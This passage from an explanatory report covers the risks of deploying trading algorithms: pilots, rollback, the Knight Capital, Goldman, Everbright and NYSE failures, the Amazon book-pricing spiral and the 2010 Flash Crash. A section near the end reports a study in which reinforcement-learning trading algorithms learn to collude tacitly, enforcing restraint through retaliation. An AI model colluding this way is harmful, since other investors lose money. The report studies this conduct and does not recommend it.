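A pilot is much less informative about what happens at full size. Take the earlier example of a strategy that should earn 0.08 percent per order but loses about 0.067 percent to its own effect on the price when it buys 1 percent of the day's volume. Under the square-root law, a pilot order a hundredth of that size loses only about 0.007 percent, so the pilot shows a profit of 0.073 percent, against 0.013 percent at full size. The pilot's result would be accurate for small orders but would greatly overstate the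 profit on full-size ones.

Other traders may also behave differently when the algorithm trades at full size. They have little reason to study one that buys €2,000 of shares at a time, but if it buys millions of euros' worth in a regular pattern, a competitor may learn to buy just ahead of it. The firm also won't find out from 200 orders a day that its systems slow down at 250,000, the number allowed at full size.

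A pilot can also miss rare market conditions. If a year has ten stressed days scattered at random, a pilot of ten trading days has about a two-in-three chance of missing them all. Stressed days tend to cluster, so the real chance is higher. The firm could keep the algorithm's trades small until a stressed day arrives, but that might take a year, and the next stressed day might be of a different kind.

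Unlike a pilot, a committee can ask what the algorithm would do if its positions were fifty times larger or the exchange halted trading. The members may get the answer wrong, but they will at least have considered the question before the limits are raised.

### Rollback

If a release causes problems, the firm may be able to roll it back by returning the live system to an earlier version. This requires a plan because it involves more than reinstalling old code. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that participants in the FCA's 2021 workshops stressed the need for comprehensive and well-tested rollback plans.

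To roll back, the firm needs an exact copy of the earlier release, including its configuration. Restoring last week's code with this week's settings creates a combination that nobody has tested. The firm also has to know which version each machine is running, and check afterwards that every machine has returned to the earlier release.

After a rollback, the old version must be able to read the data the new one has written. Suppose the new version records positions in lots of 100 shares, while the old one records single shares. The new version buys 5,000 shares and stores the number 50. After the rollback, the old version reads this as 50 shares and may buy another 4,950 to reach its target of 5,000. The old version must also be compatible with outside systems. If an exchange changed its message format over the weekend, Friday's version of the algorithm may be unable to trade on Monday.

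Before switching versions, staff should stop the algorithm, cancel its outstanding orders and compare its record of positions with the exchange's reports. Someone must have the authority to do this without waiting for a meeting. It helps to agree in advance on what will trigger a rollback, because a developer who has spent three months on a release will be tempted to try a quick fix instead.

Before rolling back, the firm also has to be reasonably sure that the new release caused the problem. If the fault is in old code or a data feed, rolling back may not help, or may do further harm, as it did at Knight Capital in 2012. When the cause is unclear, stopping all trading is usually safer than changing versions, although the firm may be left holding positions it can no longer manage automatically.

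Firms should rehearse the whole procedure. DORA says an untested recovery plan is useless, like a backup that nobody has practised restoring. Only 40 percent of respondents to its 2019 survey said their organisation ran at least one kind of recovery test on live systems every year.

Rolling back an algorithm does not undo the trades it has already made. RTS 6 requires a kill switch, but the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that this withdraws unexecuted orders. Once an order has been executed, the trade involves another party, who may already have resold the shares. Exchanges can cancel some trades made in obvious error, but a firm cannot count on this, especially if the prices were normal.

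The invented algorithm bought 180,000 shares for a client who wanted 10,000. Rolling it back after an hour stops the buying but leaves the firm with 170,000 unwanted shares, worth €3.4 million at €20 each. If the price falls by 1 percent while the firm sells them, it loses €34,000. Rolling back after ten minutes would have left it with 20,000 unwanted shares. The damage therefore depends on how quickly the firm rolls the algorithm back and how much the preset limits let it trade before then.

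### Changes that cannot start small

Some changes can't be launched on a small scale or easily reversed. If a firm raises a limit that applies to all its algorithms, they can all use the higher limit at once, and the limit is less able to contain a mistake. When an exchange replaces its trading system, every member has to move on the same day. Firms told the FCA in 2021 that major changes, particularly regulatory ones, were difficult to break into smaller pieces.

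The changes that most need a committee's judgement are those the firm can neither limit nor undo. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that putting every change through the same process leaves people unable to concentrate on the ones that need it. At an average of 95 changes a day, a board that spent five minutes on each would need almost eight hours. If it considered only the two or three of this kind, it could spend a morning on them and question the people who wrote them.

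## Losses from deployment and configuration errors

After a firm signs off a release, a technician still has to copy it to the machines that trade and switch it on. Mistakes at this stage can leave the firm trading with software that nobody approved. Three things that people call "the algorithm" may then differ:

- The reviewed code is the version that developers tested and an approver signed off.
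- The installed code is the version on each machine, and different machines may hold different versions.
- The running code is the part of the installed code that operates once the machine has read its configuration and started receiving orders.

An approval file normally describes only the reviewed code. At Knight Capital, a large US broker, the new code worked on the machines where technicians had installed it, but one machine still had an old version, which led to a loss of more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

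### Knight Capital's unused function

The fullest account of such a loss is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, an order router, received parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to trading venues.

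Knight's router contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but left in place. While it was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the function when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After that, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if activated. Knight didn't retest the function, so the fault went unnoticed, and it did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

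In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in the New York Stock Exchange's upcoming programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. On a server with the new code, "yes" would send the order to the exchange's programme, but on a server with the old code it would start Power Peg.

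Technicians began installing the new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time over successive days. One of them missed the last server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody realised that the server still had the old code.

Installing the files in stages gave Knight little protection, because the new code had nothing to do until the exchange's programme started on 1 August. That morning, all eight servers began receiving flagged orders together. The most Knight could have learned from a few trouble-free days beforehand was that the new files did not disrupt its existing business.

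A real pilot would have sent a few small flagged orders through the router first. If the router had spread them evenly and at random, the chance that 20 orders all missed the eighth server would have been:

(7/8)^20 ≈ 7%

But Knight would also have needed a cap on the router's output during the pilot, because a single order could start Power Peg and keep it trading indefinitely.

### The morning of 1 August

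At about 8:01, while the router was handling orders for pre-market trading, an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The first e-mail left about 89 minutes to act, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

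When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg for each flagged order and kept sending child orders after the parent order was filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router did not receive that information.

Over 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. This averaged about 1.9 million shares per parent order, although these were small customers' orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

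Knight's trading also gave some other traders worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and gave others better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working, which would have made sense if the new release had been at fault. But the earlier version also contained Power Peg, and flagged orders were still arriving, so the seven servers began running Power Peg, as the eighth already was.

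The earlier version had been safe in July only because no order carried the flag. Anyone planning a rollback therefore has to consider both whether the old code used to work and what orders it will now receive. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the damage whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

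### Which safeguards would have worked

The SEC identified several missing safeguards and wrote that some of them could have prevented the losses. The table separates the SEC's findings from reasonable inferences.

| Safeguard | SEC's finding | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the new code | None on the quality of the review | Would probably have missed the error, unless a reviewer objected to reusing the flag |
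| Retest of Power Peg in 2005 | Could have revealed the disabled counter | Would have worked if the test filled a whole parent order |
| Conformance test | None | Would have missed the error, which lay in the number of child orders |
| Second technician | Could have found the missed server and averted the losses | Would have worked if the technician inspected all eight servers |
| Monitoring of the e-mails | Could have prevented the losses | Would have worked if someone understood the message before 9:30 |
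| Check on the router's output | Knight lacked an adequate one | Would have stopped the trading early |
| Firm-wide capital limit | Knight had none that could block orders automatically | Would have capped the positions |

Code review and conformance testing, which take up much of an approval file, would have done the least to prevent the loss. A reviewer reads the new version and a conformance test examines one version's messages, so neither would have shown what software was on the eighth server.

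Knight had some controls. One kept a parent order's price within 9.5 percent of the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening, and it would not have stopped repeated orders at ordinary prices anyway. Senior staff also had a screen that showed unwanted positions building up from the opening. The screen gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

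How much a capital limit would have saved depends on its level. The unwanted shares went into a holding account with a limit of $2 million, which no automatic control enforced. On average, the positions grew by:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading in under a second. But the account also held positions from other sources, so a block that low might often have interrupted legitimate business. A firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the router after about three and a half minutes. If the loss had been proportional to the positions, it would have been about $35 million.

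Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier accident in October 2011. After a weekend disaster recovery test, one desk mistakenly kept using the test data to generate prices on Monday morning. The firm changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask more broadly whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

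In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate required by the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Correct wording would not have prevented the losses, because the chief executive already believed the controls were adequate.

### Goldman Sachs and a faulty setting

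On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 wrongly priced orders to US options exchanges in less than an hour. The firm had just introduced software to match its own interest in trading options with clients' orders. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a legal commentary, explains that Goldman's side of each match was only an indication of interest, which was supposed to stay inside the firm until a client's order matched it.

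An error in one router's configuration turned these indications into live orders, all priced at $1. A contract normally covers 100 shares, so selling an option worth $5 a share for $1 loses $400 per contract. Goldman stopped creating the orders and began cancelling them before the market opened, but about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening.

The SEC (2015) described two controls that should have limited the damage when it announced a $7 million settlement with Goldman, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. Goldman's price checks were much looser before the market opened than during normal hours, and the normal checks would have stopped thousands of the orders. The firm also had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing orders when messages became too frequent. These worked, but staff lifted the blocks several times. The employees responsible for the circuit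 breakers did not fully understand the firm's policy on them.

The SEC also found that Goldman's written policy on software changes left out precautions that would probably have prevented the incident. A reviewer could have read the new matching software without finding the error, because it was in a router's settings.

Goldman could have lost $500 million, according to SEC Actions, but lost about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. The error was so dangerous because the prices were low, but they were also obviously wrong, which made the error easier to reverse.

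The SEC also found that Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders that exceeded its limit, though this weakness played no part in the incident. At Knight's average rate, a firm would build up more than $4 billion of positions in 30 minutes.

### Everbright Securities and an untested button

Four days before Goldman's error, Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, tried to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares by mistake. One of its desks was trading an exchange-traded fund against the basket of shares that the fund holds. That morning the desk's trader had sent three batches of orders, each worth no more than 2 million yuan.

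According to *光大乌龙指*, an article by Ouyang Liangyi from Peking University, a trader at Everbright wanted to resend some orders and asked a programmer how the system's "re-order" function worked. The programmer pressed the button to demonstrate. The button should have bought 24 stocks, but the program called the wrong function and tried to buy 24 baskets of stocks, each worth about 1 billion yuan. Everbright had never tested the button and had been using the system for less than a month.

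Everbright's trader had a limit of 80 million yuan for the day, but the system tried to buy more than 290 times that amount. According to Everbright's own review, reproduced in Zhang's university teaching case *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, the desk used one system to generate orders and another to send them. The first produced 26,082 unintended orders in two seconds, and the second failed to check them properly against the money available. WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* reports that China's securities regulator also cited "program call errors and quota control failure". Ouyang adds that the desk was outside the firm-wide risk control system, so the risk department knew nothing about the orders.

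Everbright bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares, and the Shanghai Composite Index rose almost 6 percent in about two minutes. In its *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*, the Shanghai Stock Exchange said that each order complied with its rules on price and size. Its alarms went off and it telephoned the firm at 11:07, but by then the orders had gone through. The exchange let the trades stand because its rules for cancelling trades did not cover this case. Everbright said that its staff had cancelled orders in bulk and shut down the order-generating system, though Caixin headlined its 2013 article *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading*.

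Comparing software versions would have helped Knight but not Everbright. Everbright had approved a system for live trading without testing one of its functions, so an exact copy of that system would have had the same fault. These accounts contain no evidence that Everbright installed the wrong version.

The regulator imposed penalties of 523 million yuan for insider trading, according to *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (Cai, 2013). Everbright had sold funds and futures to protect itself before telling the public what had caused the rise. The size of the penalties therefore does not indicate how seriously the regulator viewed the software fault.

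Zhang also repeats press reports that investigators found the programs had been changed four times, and that Everbright's programmers had modified the trading system overnight. If so, the machines no longer held the code that had run that morning. A firm needs to keep a protected copy of each release, with its settings, so that investigators can establish what was running.

### More recent cases

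Detailed public accounts often appear years later, so the newest well-documented cases date from 2023. In March 2026 the SEC published a settled order against the New York Stock Exchange over a failure in January 2023. The exchange is a venue, not a trading firm, but it made a very similar mistake.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), staff switched on a backup trading system one evening for maintenance. Afterwards they ran the shutdown commands on the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automatic check then failed, both because the maintenance was incomplete and because the backup was still on. Staff noticed only the incomplete maintenance and marked the check as resolved without investigating fully or asking a supervisor.

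Overnight the backup sent out empty price quotes for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 securities. The main system treated any security with a quote as having already had its opening auction, which gathers orders and sets the day's first price. Staff discovered the running backup at 1:48 a.m., shut it down and restarted the main system. But the restarted system reloaded the misleading information from another system, much as Knight's restored servers went on receiving flagged orders. At 9:30 the main system skipped all 2,824 auctions. The exchange announced at 9:48 that everything was normal, but its staff did not learn of the missing auctions until about 10:09. Thousands of trades were later cancelled.

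Two weeks before that failure, a broker's order to sell 140,000 shares of a stock pushed its price from $0.13 to $0.0002 in less than a minute. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* reports that the broker normally paused customer orders above 40 percent of a stock's average daily volume. This order was for 384 percent, but it was not paused because a coding error had labelled one of the firm's algorithms as an internal route, and internal routes were exempt. Nasdaq found that the firm's controls had been deficient since September 2020. A person approving that algorithm could have seen the volume limit in the file without knowing that it did not apply to the algorithm.

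Often the only source on an incident from the past few months is a brief notice. LeapRate's *IG Securities Japan Order Fill Problem* (2026) reports that on 29 October some of the broker's orders traded at unintended prices or were delayed for about two hours. The report gives no cause, so the incident cannot be counted as a deployment error.

### What famous failures leave out

These cases show how deployment errors can cause losses, but not how often they do. Knight became famous because its loss was so large. A firm that discovers before the market opens that it missed a server has no reason to announce it, and one that loses $20,000 will probably not attract an investigation. The FCA's figures on technology changes include successful changes as well as failed ones, but they do not isolate trading algorithms.

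Famous cases also over-represent errors that are easy to see. Nasdaq (2023) describes a much less visible one at Goldman Sachs. After a software upgrade, the firm marked 59,981,252 short sales (sales of shares the seller does not own) as ordinary sales between October 2015 and April 2018. These were roughly 90,000 orders per trading day, but less than 1 percent of the firm's sell orders for its own account. The error could continue because the trades themselves looked normal.

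It is also hard to learn from disasters alone which safeguards work. Suppose 90 percent of firms have no second technician checking installations. About nine in ten disasters would happen at those firms even if the check were useless. To measure its value, a regulator would need to compare error rates at firms with and without it. The case for a second check at Knight is stronger, because the account shows exactly what the technician would have found.

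### Making the running version match the approved one

Copying files by hand invites the mistake that Knight's technician made. Suppose a technician misses a server once in 1,000 copies, and a firm with eight servers makes 50 releases a year. That is 400 copies, and the chance of at least one miss during the year is:

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%

A second technician who catches nine misses in ten would reduce this to about 4 percent. An automated installer can do better by copying the same files to every server on a list and reporting any failure. But the list must be complete, and the installer can spread a bad release faster than a person could, so a firm should keep the staged launch.

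The firm should then check the result independently of the installer. A computer can reduce a set of files to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Before the market opens, each server can calculate the fingerprint of its own code and configuration, and the firm can compare it with the approved one. At Knight, this check would have shown that one of the eight servers did not match. It could also expose secret edits such as those alleged at Two Sigma.

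A mismatch should prevent the server from trading. If it only produces a warning, staff may ignore it, as they did at Knight, or mark it as resolved, as they did at the New York Stock Exchange. Staff will sometimes have a good reason to override the block, but a second person should have to agree. The check should also cover which machines are running, since the exchange's backup could have caused the failure even with approved code.

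Matching fingerprints show only that the firm is running what it approved. If Goldman's faulty setting was part of the approved configuration, it would have passed this check. Firms also need to test the release with its live settings and keep an independent limit on the orders it can send. The SEC required Knight to hire an outside consultant to review these areas, including how it installed code, whether its capital limits could block orders automatically, and how it responded to incidents.

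Removing the unused Power Peg code beforehand would have been Knight's easiest safeguard, because the flag would then have had nothing dangerous to activate. Developers tend to postpone deleting unused code because the deletion needs testing and brings no visible benefit. Knight was trying to delete Power Peg in the release that went wrong. It would have been safer to delete the function first, confirm that it was gone from all eight servers, and then install the new code with a flag that no earlier version had used.

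## Why algorithms approved one by one can fail together

Knight Capital's losses came from old code that nobody meant to run. A market can also fail when every firm is running exactly the release it approved, because each algorithm's orders change the prices and volumes that other algorithms respond to. Most backtests leave out this effect, so two algorithms that are each safe in a market that doesn't respond to them may be unsafe together.

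### Two booksellers on Amazon

A simple example comes from outside finance. In spring 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon and found two new copies for sale, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) worked out how the prices got so high in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

Two booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were setting their prices by computer. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have to buy a copy if a customer ordered one, so its price had to cover that purchase.

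Each rule is harmless against a fixed price. If the rival's price stays at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, and neither price moves again. Both programs would pass a backtest on recorded prices. Together, they multiplied the price in each round by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price rose by about 27 percent a day and peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Somebody evidently noticed, because profnath's price dropped to $106.23 the next day and bordeebook's fell to $134.97 soon after. If the two programs had continued from these prices, they would have passed the old peak after 51 more rounds.

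The highest safe mark-up for bordeebook's program depended on profnath's discount, so a more careful reading of bordeebook's program would not have revealed the problem. Any mark-up above 0.17 percent (1 ÷ 0.9983 ≈ 1.0017) would have sent prices upwards. But either seller could have prevented the spiral without knowing about the other, for example by capping its own price at $1,000. Eisen noted that the programs had no check for absurd prices.

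### The feedback product

The figure of 1.268 is a feedback product, the strength of one program's response multiplied by the strength of the other's. When each seller sets its price as a multiple of the other's, prices rise without limit if the product is above one and fall towards zero if it is below one.

Trading algorithms often respond to changes in price, and for them the product measures how much further change each change causes. If it is above one, every round of responses is larger than the last. If it is below one, the rounds shrink, and an initial fall of 1 percent grows to a total of:

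1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g) percent

where g is the feedback product. Suppose ten firms each have an algorithm that limits losses by selling 300 futures contracts whenever the price falls 1 percent, and every 1,000 contracts sold push the price down another 0.2 percent. In a thin market, with few buyers, the same sales push it down twice as far.

| | One firm's algorithm alone | All ten together |
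|---|---|---|
| Feedback product, normal market | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Total fall after an initial 1 percent | 1.06% | 2.5% |
| Feedback product, thin market | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Total fall after an initial 1 percent | 1.14% | No limit until something else stops it |

A careful firm might test its algorithm in a simulated thin market that responds to the algorithm's orders. It would find that the algorithm turns a 1 percent fall into a 1.14 percent fall, and could reasonably approve it. But all ten firms could run the same test, get the same result, and release algorithms that together cause a crash.

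### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen. Staff of the CFTC and SEC investigated, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their findings at length.

A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. it started a selling algorithm programmed to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

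Over the previous three days, this market had traded about 5,900 contracts a minute. Someone testing the algorithm on data from those days would have expected it to sell about 530 contracts a minute and finish in roughly two hours 20 minutes. It actually sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, about five times as fast.

Some of the extra volume had other causes, since the market was already unusually volatile. But the algorithm's own sales also added to the volume it was following. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the regulators' report, describes this feedback as the cause of the crash. Fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each resale counted as volume and so made the algorithm sell more, even though no investor had arrived to buy and keep the contracts.

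A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands v times within the minute, including the original sale. Selling 1,000 contracts then creates 1,000v of volume, so the algorithm sells another 90v contracts in the next minute. The feedback product is 0.09 × v. If contracts change hands five times, the product is 0.45, and the algorithm settles at selling about 1.8 times as fast as everyone else's trading alone would justify. If they change hands twelve times, the product is above one, and the selling keeps accelerating until the order is complete.

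### Fast traders who behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues studied how traders responded, using confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May by more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. They measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price changed, and checked whether the pattern was different during the crash.

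Market Makers changed their behaviour significantly as prices fell, but High Frequency Traders did not. This suggests that a test designed to catch unusual behaviour by the High Frequency Traders' algorithms might have found nothing. However, the study covers only completed trades, and it treats each group as a whole, so a single firm could have behaved oddly without changing its group's pattern much.

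The combined holdings of the two groups never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while one seller wanted to sell 75,000. Shortly before the fall ended, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Keeping holdings small is sensible for each firm, and an approver would probably insist on it. But when many firms reach their limits at about the same time, they stop buying while others still want to sell.

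As a group, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought during the fall. Most of the difference went to traders who were probably buying futures and selling the matching shares, and their share sales spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting in the E-mini market, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

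### The dispute over causes

Prosecutors later also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London who had used a program to place large sell orders that he did not intend to fill, a practice called spoofing. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades may have contributed to the crash.

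Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They analysed orders by the millisecond and found almost no relationship between large orders placed far from the current price, as his were, and later price movements. They found that the data fitted the regulators' account of a large sale in an unsettled market, but could not rule out that some firms' algorithms were watching for orders like Sarao's and withdrew because of them.

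In a third paper with that title, Menkveld and Yueshen offer suggestive evidence for a different mechanism. Arbitrage normally keeps prices on different markets in line, so a seller on one market can reach buyers on all of them. If arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in that one market. In support of this, INSEAD Knowledge reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash.

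All these explanations involve traders or programs responding to one another, and none requires a coding error. But the Flash Crash is a less clear-cut example than the Amazon case, because any reviewer could have objected to an algorithm selling $4.1 billion with no price limit. With a limit, the algorithm would have stopped selling as the price fell, although the other traders' responses might still have caused a smaller crash.

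### Algorithms that learn to collude

Interacting algorithms can also do harm without a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several algorithms receive private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on it, the price moves quickly towards that value and leaves them little profit. They would earn more in total if they all traded less, as a cartel would, but each could then gain in the short run by trading more than the others.

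The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table estimating how profitable each order size is in each situation, and updates it after every trade. A situation is defined by the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. At first the algorithm often picks order sizes at random, but later it mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. The algorithms cannot communicate, and each is rewarded only for its own profit. Yet they learned to earn more than they would under competition, across a wide range of market conditions.

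Dou and colleagues found that this happens in two ways. When prices are informative, the algorithms learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. An algorithm that trades too much makes a large price movement likely, and the others then trade aggressively, which reduces everyone's profits. This works as a punishment, although nobody programmed it. This behavior requires a market with little random trading and many investors who ignore short-term news.

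In noisier markets, the algorithms collude because they learn badly. Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order when other traders happen to be buying, and does poorly because the price is high. It lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and seldom tries them again, so it may never discover that it was only unlucky. If a large order does well by luck, the algorithm repeats it and soon corrects the mistake. Because the mistakes caused by bad luck last longer, the algorithms gradually stop trading aggressively.

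Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the algorithms have no agreement or intent. The objection is fair and matters in law, because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, but the other investors lose money whatever the behavior is called.

These results come from a model, and real firms may use different learning methods. The Dutch regulator found no firm in its 2022 sample trading with reinforcement learning, though Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has since approved a Nasdaq order type based on it. If such algorithms become common, reviewers will not find the collusion by reading the code, because the code only instructs the algorithms to make money.

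A tester could detect some collusion by simulating several learning algorithms together, making one trade aggressively for a single period, and checking whether the others retaliate. But algorithms that collude through bad learning don't retaliate, so they would pass this test. To catch them, the tester would have to compare their profits with the competitive level, which economists can calculate in a model but not in a real market.

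### Who could test the whole market

RTS 6 requires each firm to ensure that its algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading, but the firm cannot run its rivals' algorithms to check this. A venue sees only the orders its members send it. A supervisor can demand records from everyone, but usually does so after something has gone wrong. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives 30 September as the date of the main findings, almost five months after the crash.

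Aldrich and colleagues pointed out that even then, analysts could not see the specifications of the algorithms that had been trading. The E-mini was also unusually easy to study because all its trading takes place on one venue, while shares trade on many.

One proposal is for a neutral organisation to run many firms' algorithms together in a shared simulator. Firms could submit their programs in a form that hides the code, but the CFTC's failure to get access to source code suggests that many would still refuse. The number of combinations is another obstacle. With 200 algorithms there are 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, and the results go out of date whenever a firm changes its software. The organisation could run all 200 at once, but it would learn little about what happens when some of them switch off.

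A supervisor could learn much of what it needs from less sensitive information than code. It could ask each firm how many contracts its algorithms would buy or sell if the price fell by 1, 3 or 5 percent within a minute, and add up the answers. In the ten-firm example, the total for a 1 percent fall would be sales of 3,000 contracts, from which the supervisor could calculate the feedback product of 0.6. The method would work less well for algorithms that respond to volume or to other traders' waiting orders, and firms might not know how much their algorithms would trade in a severe fall.

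A firm could also run many copies of its own algorithm in one simulated market, on the assumption that some rivals have had similar ideas. Ten copies of the loss-limiting algorithm would reproduce the crash in the thin market. Two copies of bordeebook's rule would raise the price by 61 percent a round, and two of profnath's would undercut each other towards zero, so both sellers would have learned that they needed price limits. But this test misses dangers that arise between different kinds of algorithm. The 2010 selling algorithm was dangerous in combination with fast traders, but two copies of it would affect each other only slightly, since each would sell just 9 contracts for every 100 the other sold.

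The 2011 US guidance told banks to consider a related problem, aggregate model risk, which comes from interactions between their models and from assumptions or data that several models share. A bank that checks for this could find two of its own trading desks reacting to each other. It would not find a problem that involves other firms unless it made assumptions about what those firms would do.

### Pausing the market

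As a safeguard, exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far and require no knowledge of any algorithm. The one that stopped the E-mini's fall is triggered by stop orders, which customers leave with the exchange to sell automatically if the price drops to a set level. If executing these orders would move the price more than six index points, the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, after which the exchange restarts trading with an auction.

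A five-second pause is long for an algorithm, and it breaks the loop of responses whatever started it. The recovery began almost immediately after the pause, but Aldrich and colleagues question whether the pause caused it. During the crash, reports of trades in a large share fund had been arriving later and later. At about the time of the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began labelling those reports as late, so traders may have decided that their data were usable again.

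The pause also covered only one market. After E-mini trading had resumed, shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent by 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Pauses therefore need to be coordinated between venues. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan expected the reforms that followed to help but not to rule out another crash with a different trigger.

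A circuit breaker also does nothing about collusion, which keeps price movements moderate.

### Why most days pass without a crash

A sceptic could reply that thousands of algorithms interact every day and markets almost always work. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* observes that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. Testing the whole market would be expensive, and the 2010 crash was mostly over within half an hour.

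Markets usually work because many traders buy when a price falls too far. If other firms in the invented example bought 1,500 contracts for every 1 percent fall, they would absorb half the selling and reduce the feedback product from 0.6 to 0.3. But once those firms reach their limits and can't buy more contracts, the product returns to 0.6, or to 1.2 in a thin market. A long run of calm days shows that the product was below one on those days, but it is weak evidence that the product will stay below one when the buyers have gone.

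Sudden price swings of this kind have happened again. Kirilenko and colleagues mention one in US government bonds on 15 October 2014, when prices shot up instead of down, and the pound had a flash crash on 7 October 2016. Such events are still rare, which is a good argument against making every firm wait for a market-wide test before each release. It is a weaker argument against an occasional exercise run by a supervisor, which would be far less burdensome. Calm days are no evidence against collusion, since a market in which algorithms had learned to trade cautiously would look calm every day.

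## August 2007: tested strategies that failed together

Algorithms can also fail together over several days, without a crash that the public notices. In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds (private investment funds) that chose shares by computer had unprecedented losses, although the wider stock market was fairly calm until Thursday. Most of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others, so gains and losses from a move in the whole market would roughly cancel out.

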